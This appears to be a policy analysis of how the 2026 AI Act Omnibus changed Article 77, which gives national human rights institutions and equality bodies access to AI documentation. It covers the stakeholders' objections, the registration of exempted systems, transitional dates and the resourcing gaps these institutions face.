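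IHREC's first concern was the threshold for seeing documents. It agreed with ENNHRI and Equinet that the Act does not require a "reasoned request" for documents, since only the paragraph on testing uses that term, and that the note should not add this requirement. The Omnibus did not add it either. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems, because IHREC accepted that a body should give minimal reasons, and it's hard to show that a document is necessary without giving any.

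IHREC wanted regulators to pass on serious-incident reports by the next working day and to send routine notifications within short, fixed periods. It also wanted them to refer possible risks to Article 77 authorities before deciding whether to open a formal evaluation. The draft defined a "reasonable time" for testing partly by the regulator's capacity, which could excuse long delays at an understaffed regulator. IHREC preferred to base it on the severity of the risk, with maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent cases. The Omnibus later required access to documents "without undue delay" but did not specify a number of days.

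IHREC also complained that the draft left out the right to accessible language and format. It wanted the requesting body to choose between raw data and an intelligible version. It also argued that documentation the body cannot understand is "by definition" insufficient, so the body could then request a test. That reading would settle the question the legislators left open when they did not adopt Equinet's wording on unclear documentation. The argument is reasonable, since nobody can establish an infringement from a file they can't read, but a regulator could instead have someone explain the file, which would usually be quicker and cheaper than a test.

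The draft proposed that regulators consult the Article 77 authority on the test plan, deal with a contact person there during the test, and share the detailed outputs and conclusions. IHREC asked for involvement at every stage so that the method would address the rights question under investigation. In the hiring case, for example, a test of overall accuracy could show that the tool works well without ever comparing applicants by age.

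IHREC also suggested a single national gateway for Article 77 notifications and cooperation, partly to keep Ireland's nine authorities from making duplicate requests.

No final version of the revised note seems to be public as of early December 2026, and the Omnibus has made parts of the draft out of date. For example, IHREC had asked for the note to confirm that Article 77 itself allowed direct requests to providers and deployers, but under the 2026 text those requests go through the regulator.

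ENNHRI does not seem to have published a practical guide to Article 77 for its members either. Its home page, *Promoting and protecting human rights across wider Europe*, reports that more than 25 NHRI representatives discussed topics including the impact of AI at a training event in Zagreb in June 2026. Equality bodies have more detailed help in Mittelstadt's (2024) handbook, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, which Equinet published. NHRIs that are also equality bodies can use it, but it predates the new route. The Council of Europe's *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* address both equality bodies and other national human rights structures.

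### What authorities can request before December 2027

Authorities have held these powers since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under Article 113, which makes no exception for Article 77. The duties to document high-risk systems now start later, on 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For the first 16 months, authorities can therefore request documents about hiring, credit and policing systems that the Act does not yet require anyone to write.

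The EU legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up their regulators. ENNHRI and Equinet disagreed in the March 2026 statement that the College voor de Rechten van de Mens sent to the Dutch senate. They argued that the standards are voluntary, that the Commission could have issued its own specifications, and that governments' slow preparation did not justify postponing people's protection. The argument about standards is fairly strong legally, but documents would have been of limited use to an NHRI in a country with no working regulator to follow up on them.

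Some of the gap will last beyond 2027. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 and stays essentially the same may therefore never need a technical file. Recital 39 extends this exemption to new copies of the same model, as long as one copy was lawfully on the market before those dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

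Requests can still produce some information before December 2027. An NHRI can ask a regulator what it has learned from enforcing the bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025, and the new ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It can also ask about the Act's transparency rules, which mostly began to apply in August 2026. A company that uses sensitive personal data to detect bias already has to record why it needed that data, and an NHRI could argue that this record is maintained under the Act. Some providers will also have prepared their technical files early, but they could refuse to share them because it is uncertain whether a file counts as created under the Act before the Act requires it.

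Article 77 authorities probably cannot request testing of high-risk systems, the only systems for which it is available, until the rules that define those systems apply. Most of the reports that regulators must make without a request will probably be delayed for the same reason. Article 79 is the main exception, because it also covers prohibited systems and breaches of the transparency rules. Until the high-risk rules apply, an NHRI that receives a complaint about hiring software will mostly have to rely on its national powers, or on a data protection authority's power to obtain information under the General Data Protection Regulation.

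## ENNHRI's objections on independence and resources

ENNHRI and Equinet set out their objections to the new Article 77 in a joint statement on 12 March 2026, while the Council and Parliament were still considering the Omnibus. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens passed the statement on to the Dutch senate. The networks wanted authorities to keep direct access to information. They also said the new duty to help regulators should not affect their members' independence or add to their work. They argued the point about independence in detail but mentioned resources only briefly.

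### The argument for direct access

The argument starts from the 2024 wording of *Article 77*, which did not specify whom authorities had to ask. ENNHRI and Equinet inferred that their members could go straight to a company. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, read the text the same way in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), although both were friendlier to the amendment. No court has tested this reading, but it seems sound.

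Even with direct access, an NHRI would have depended on the market surveillance authority for certain high-risk systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves. Under Article 78, in the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the technical documentation for these systems stays on those authorities' premises, and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority may see it.

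The networks expected that if every request had to go through the regulator, the result would be delays, filtered information, and dependence on the regulator's capacity and willingness to act. The Irish commission (IHREC) had made much the same prediction in its December 2025 *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, where it warned of refusals and "procedural gatekeeping".

The Commission, by contrast, called the amendments "technical in nature" in its proposal and gave that as a reason for not doing an impact assessment. It expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same because the amendments did not change which systems are regulated or the substantive requirements for them. This does not answer the networks' objection, because the rules for a hiring tool can stay the same while it becomes harder for anyone outside the regulator to find out whether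 the tool breaks them.

The networks also complained that the public had not had an adequate chance to comment. The Commission had received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a call for evidence that autumn. But these covered the EU's digital rules broadly, so the totals are weak evidence of how many people had considered Article 77.

The EDPB and EDPS made a better case for the new route. They welcomed a central contact point because it would reduce companies' administrative work. Otherwise every authority on a long national list could write separately to the same bank about one credit-scoring tool. However, the EDPB and EDPS also warned that making the regulator the only route could turn out to be less efficient, and they attached conditions:

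- The regulator should act strictly as an administrative contact point that passes requests on. It should not assess whether a request is necessary or proportionate.
- The change should not affect the independence and existing powers of data protection authorities.
- The regulator should provide the information without undue delay, including when the request crosses a border, and the law should set out a workable procedure for cross-border cases.

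The data protection bodies were also worried about gatekeeping. They wanted to limit what the regulator could do with a request, whereas ENNHRI and Equinet wanted to let their members bypass the regulator.

The new paragraph 1a makes access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", and the networks objected that this created legal uncertainty. The objection is a little overstated, since the main conditions, necessity and jurisdiction, were already in the 2024 text. But under the new route the regulator will be the first to apply them, and much depends on whose view prevails when it and an NHRI disagree about whether the NHRI needs a document. Suppose an NHRI suspects disability discrimination and asks for details of a tool's training data, but the regulator thinks the instructions for use are enough. If the regulator's view prevails, the regulator has decided how far the NHRI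 can investigate.

Some evidence also supports the worry about regulators' capacity. Most member states were still missing at least one of their two required regulators in June 2026, so an NHRI in one of those countries may have nobody to contact, or only a new office that is still hiring.

On the other hand, a company has more reason to answer a regulator fully. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces Article 99(5), which allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a "national competent authority". The Act defines that term to cover market surveillance and notifying authorities, not NHRIs. A company would therefore risk this fine if it sent an incomplete file to the regulator, but not if it sent one to an NHRI. An NHRI with no powers to compel anyone could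 get more complete documents by asking through the regulator, even if they arrive later.

### Equality law and the Paris Principles

ENNHRI and Equinet also argued that higher or parallel standards already entitle their members to effective access. For equality bodies, they cited Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499, one of the two 2024 directives on standards for these bodies. They said it requires states to enable equality bodies to establish facts and to give them effective rights to the information they need to determine whether discrimination has occurred. They said the amendment "could even conflict" with this.

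A direct conflict seems unlikely. The directive requires member states to give equality bodies this access, which they can do through national law regardless of the AI Act. The final Omnibus also states that Article 77 does not affect authorities' existing powers. The networks' argument would be stronger if a state relied on Article 77 alone to meet its duty under the directive, because access that depends on another office might not be effective.

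For NHRIs, the networks cited the committee that accredits them under the Paris Principles. According to the joint statement, the committee's guidance requires NHRIs to have free access to inspect any documents without prior written notice. Having to wait for a regulator to act on a request clearly falls short of that. But the Principles are a standard for the institution as a whole, to be met through the national law that sets it up. They are not binding EU law and do not oblige the EU to provide the same access in every regulation.

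The networks showed that Article 77 could have filled a gap for institutions with weak national powers, and that the amendment makes it less useful for this. That is a good policy argument against the amendment, but it does not show that the amendment is unlawful.

### What changed before adoption

Comparing the Commission's proposal with the final text shows which concerns the legislators accepted.

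| | Proposal of November 2025 | Text adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route for requests | Through the market surveillance authority | The same |
| Access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article" | Included | The same |
| Speed | No requirement | "without undue delay" |
| Authorities' existing powers and independence | Not mentioned | Article 77 is "without prejudice" to them |
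| Mutual assistance | A binding duty | A binding duty that must respect each side's powers and independence |
| Resources for Article 77 authorities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

ENNHRI and Equinet did not get their main request, which concerned the route. They did better on independence, but it is unclear how much they influenced the result. The EDPB and EDPS had recommended the exact phrase "without undue delay" in January. But those two bodies had asked for protection only for data protection authorities, while the final clause covers every Article 77 authority, which is closer to what the networks wanted. The Irish commission had also asked for safeguards.

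The legislators left the data protection bodies' first condition out of Article 77, so nothing in the article stops a regulator from assessing whether a request is necessary. They also did not add a procedure for cross-border requests or say what an authority can do if the regulator refuses. An NHRI would probably have to complain or go to court under national law, which could take far longer than the original request.

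The networks also failed to get the duty of mutual assistance moved to a recital, where it would have guided interpretation without being binding. This may have benefited NHRIs, because the same paragraph obliges regulators to cooperate with them and exchange information where necessary. Moving it would have weakened NHRIs' own claim to regulators' help.

### Two institutions and a bank's files

The clause preserving existing powers is much more useful to some NHRIs than to others. Suppose that in 2029 several people complain that a credit-scoring tool used by a private bank rejects applicants born abroad. The bank is the deployer, and the provider is a software company in another member state.

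Greece's National Commission for Human Rights could use its powers under Greek law to ask the bank directly for its lending policy, its correspondence with the software company and its own checks on the tool's results. The Omnibus does not change this. The commission could send an Article 77 request to the regulator at the same time and compare the two sets of documents, which would make it harder for the regulator to leave anything out unnoticed.

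A hypothetical institution has a mandate that covers discrimination by private companies, but it can demand documents only from public authorities. It can ask the bank for help, but the bank can decline. The 2024 text would have let it request the bank's and the provider's AI Act documentation directly, whereas under the 2026 text it has to ask the regulator and wait. The clause on existing powers does not help, because the institution never had the power to demand documents from private companies.

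The final text therefore best protects the institutions that needed Article 77 least. The second institution still has a legal right to the documents, and the regulator must ask the bank or provider for them where necessary. But if the regulator is slow or refuses, the institution has no other way to get them.

The software company is a problem for both institutions. Greek powers may be of little use against a company with no office in Greece, so the Greek commission might also have to rely on its regulator, which might then need help from the regulator in the provider's country. The EDPB and EDPS had this kind of chain of requests in mind when they asked for clearer cross-border rules. Direct access under the 2024 text could have avoided the chain if the provider cooperated, though it is unclear how an NHRI would have forced a foreign company to cooperate.

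### Registering systems that providers call low-risk

The networks' first recommendation was to keep requiring providers to register a system in the public EU database when they exempt it from the high-risk rules, for instance because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission had proposed ending this requirement.

A company might sell software for sorting job applications and claim an exemption on the grounds that it only prepares them for a human recruiter. If the software actually ranks candidates, the exemption may not apply. An NHRI that sees the company's registration entry can ask questions, but without the entry it may never learn that the software exists or that the company has claimed an exemption. ENNHRI and Equinet said that without registration, it would become "almost impossible" for affected people and Article 77 authorities to check whether providers were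 using the exemption lawfully. They added that registration helps authorities check whether a deployer should have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and that EU law already has stricter registration rules for medical devices and electrical equipment.

The Commission argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so requiring providers to register them would be disproportionate. But this assumes that the provider has classified the system correctly, which registration lets others check. The EDPB and EDPS thought that ending registration would encourage providers to claim the exemption without thinking it through. They also pointed out that it would save little, since the Commission itself estimated €100 each for at most 1,485 companies, or €148,500 a year. The Commission expected the proposal as a whole to save at least €297 million.

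The networks won the main point on registration. Recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final Omnibus, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and keeps it in a simplified form. The networks again had allies, including the data protection bodies and civil society groups, so the outcome does not show that their influence alone was responsible.

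The simplification may have reduced transparency more than it seems. In EDRi's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* (15 April 2026), digital-rights campaigners complained that Parliament's and the Council's positions both left out of the database the countries where a system is on sale and the provider's reason for exempting it. Since both legislators wanted to drop these items, the final negotiations probably did not restore them. Rights groups also concluded, in a joint analysis introduced by AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, that the final deal weakens transparency.

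The provider's reason is the most useful item for an NHRI, because it is the claim the NHRI would want to check. If the database no longer includes it, the NHRI has to request the provider's written assessment through the regulator. The new route in Article 77 therefore matters more when providers have to publish less. The EDPB and EDPS had similarly said that clear rules on access would be even more important if registration ended.

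### Money, staff and technical expertise

ENNHRI and Equinet said that the duty of mutual assistance must take account of authorities' "available resources" and should not give them additional responsibilities. Their statement doesn't show how large the shortage of resources is, because it gives no figures on their members' budgets or on how many members employ someone with technical training, but there is a clear gap in the law.

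The AI Act and the Omnibus provide for the resources of the other public bodies involved. Article 70 requires member states to equip their market surveillance authorities adequately. Recital 29 of the Omnibus says that the Commission should give its AI Office enough money and permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. It gave no such estimate for Article 77 authorities. The Commission argued that member states would save money because the AI Office would take over supervising some systems, but any such savings would be made by market surveillance authorities, not NHRIs.

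The two 2024 directives set binding minimum standards for equality bodies' resources, and the networks stressed that these standards matter especially when a state gives an equality body new tasks. Eight of the 13 NHRIs in the table above are also equality bodies. The other five, in Austria, Bulgaria, Greece, Lithuania and Spain, have no equivalent guarantee in EU law. Even for the eight, the directives cover only equality work, so the Dutch institute could not easily rely on them to ask for more money to investigate an AI system's effect on fair trials.

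An NHRI can also raise poor funding when it is reviewed for accreditation under the Paris Principles. This puts some pressure on the government, but reviews are infrequent, and a poor grade would harm the institution before it affected the finance ministry.

Article 77 creates several new kinds of work for an NHRI. Its staff have to understand technical documentation well enough to notice what is missing. If the NHRI requests a test, they should help to design it and interpret the results. Regulators can in turn ask the NHRI for help. Article 78 also requires the NHRI to protect companies' confidential files with adequate cybersecurity measures and to delete data it no longer needs.

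Some invented numbers give a rough idea of the workload. If an NHRI made 20 requests for documents a year and spent eight working days on each, that would take 160 days. Two tests at 20 days each would bring the total to 200 days, or about one full-time post. A large ombudsman's office could probably absorb this, but in an institution with 20 employees it would be 5% of the staff. The post would also require technical expertise, since a lawyer could handle the correspondence but might not spot that a provider had tested its tool on unsuitable data.

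Sharing experts would help with this. Several authorities in one country could employ a technical team together, or a group of NHRIs could hire the same contractor when they need a test. The regulator's own specialists could also explain a file, but relying on them entirely to understand a system would make an NHRI less independent. The networks' two objections conflict here, because an NHRI with little money benefits if the regulator obtains and explains the documents, but the investigation becomes less independent as the regulator does more of this work.

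Article 77 requests cannot have caused staff shortages at NHRIs in 2025, because the power is only a few months old. An NHRI that was short of staff that year may have had too little money to handle its ordinary complaints, or may have taken on other new mandates under EU law. Preparing for Article 77 through training and recruitment could already have cost something, but a budget figure for the whole institution would not show that spending separately.

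IHREC's *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules*, made to Ireland's consultation on how to implement the Act, already included the resourcing of Article 77 bodies in one of its headings. National governments are the right audience for this complaint because they decide which institutions to list and set most of those institutions' budgets. The Omnibus does not prevent them from funding a technical post at each institution before the first compulsory files arrive.
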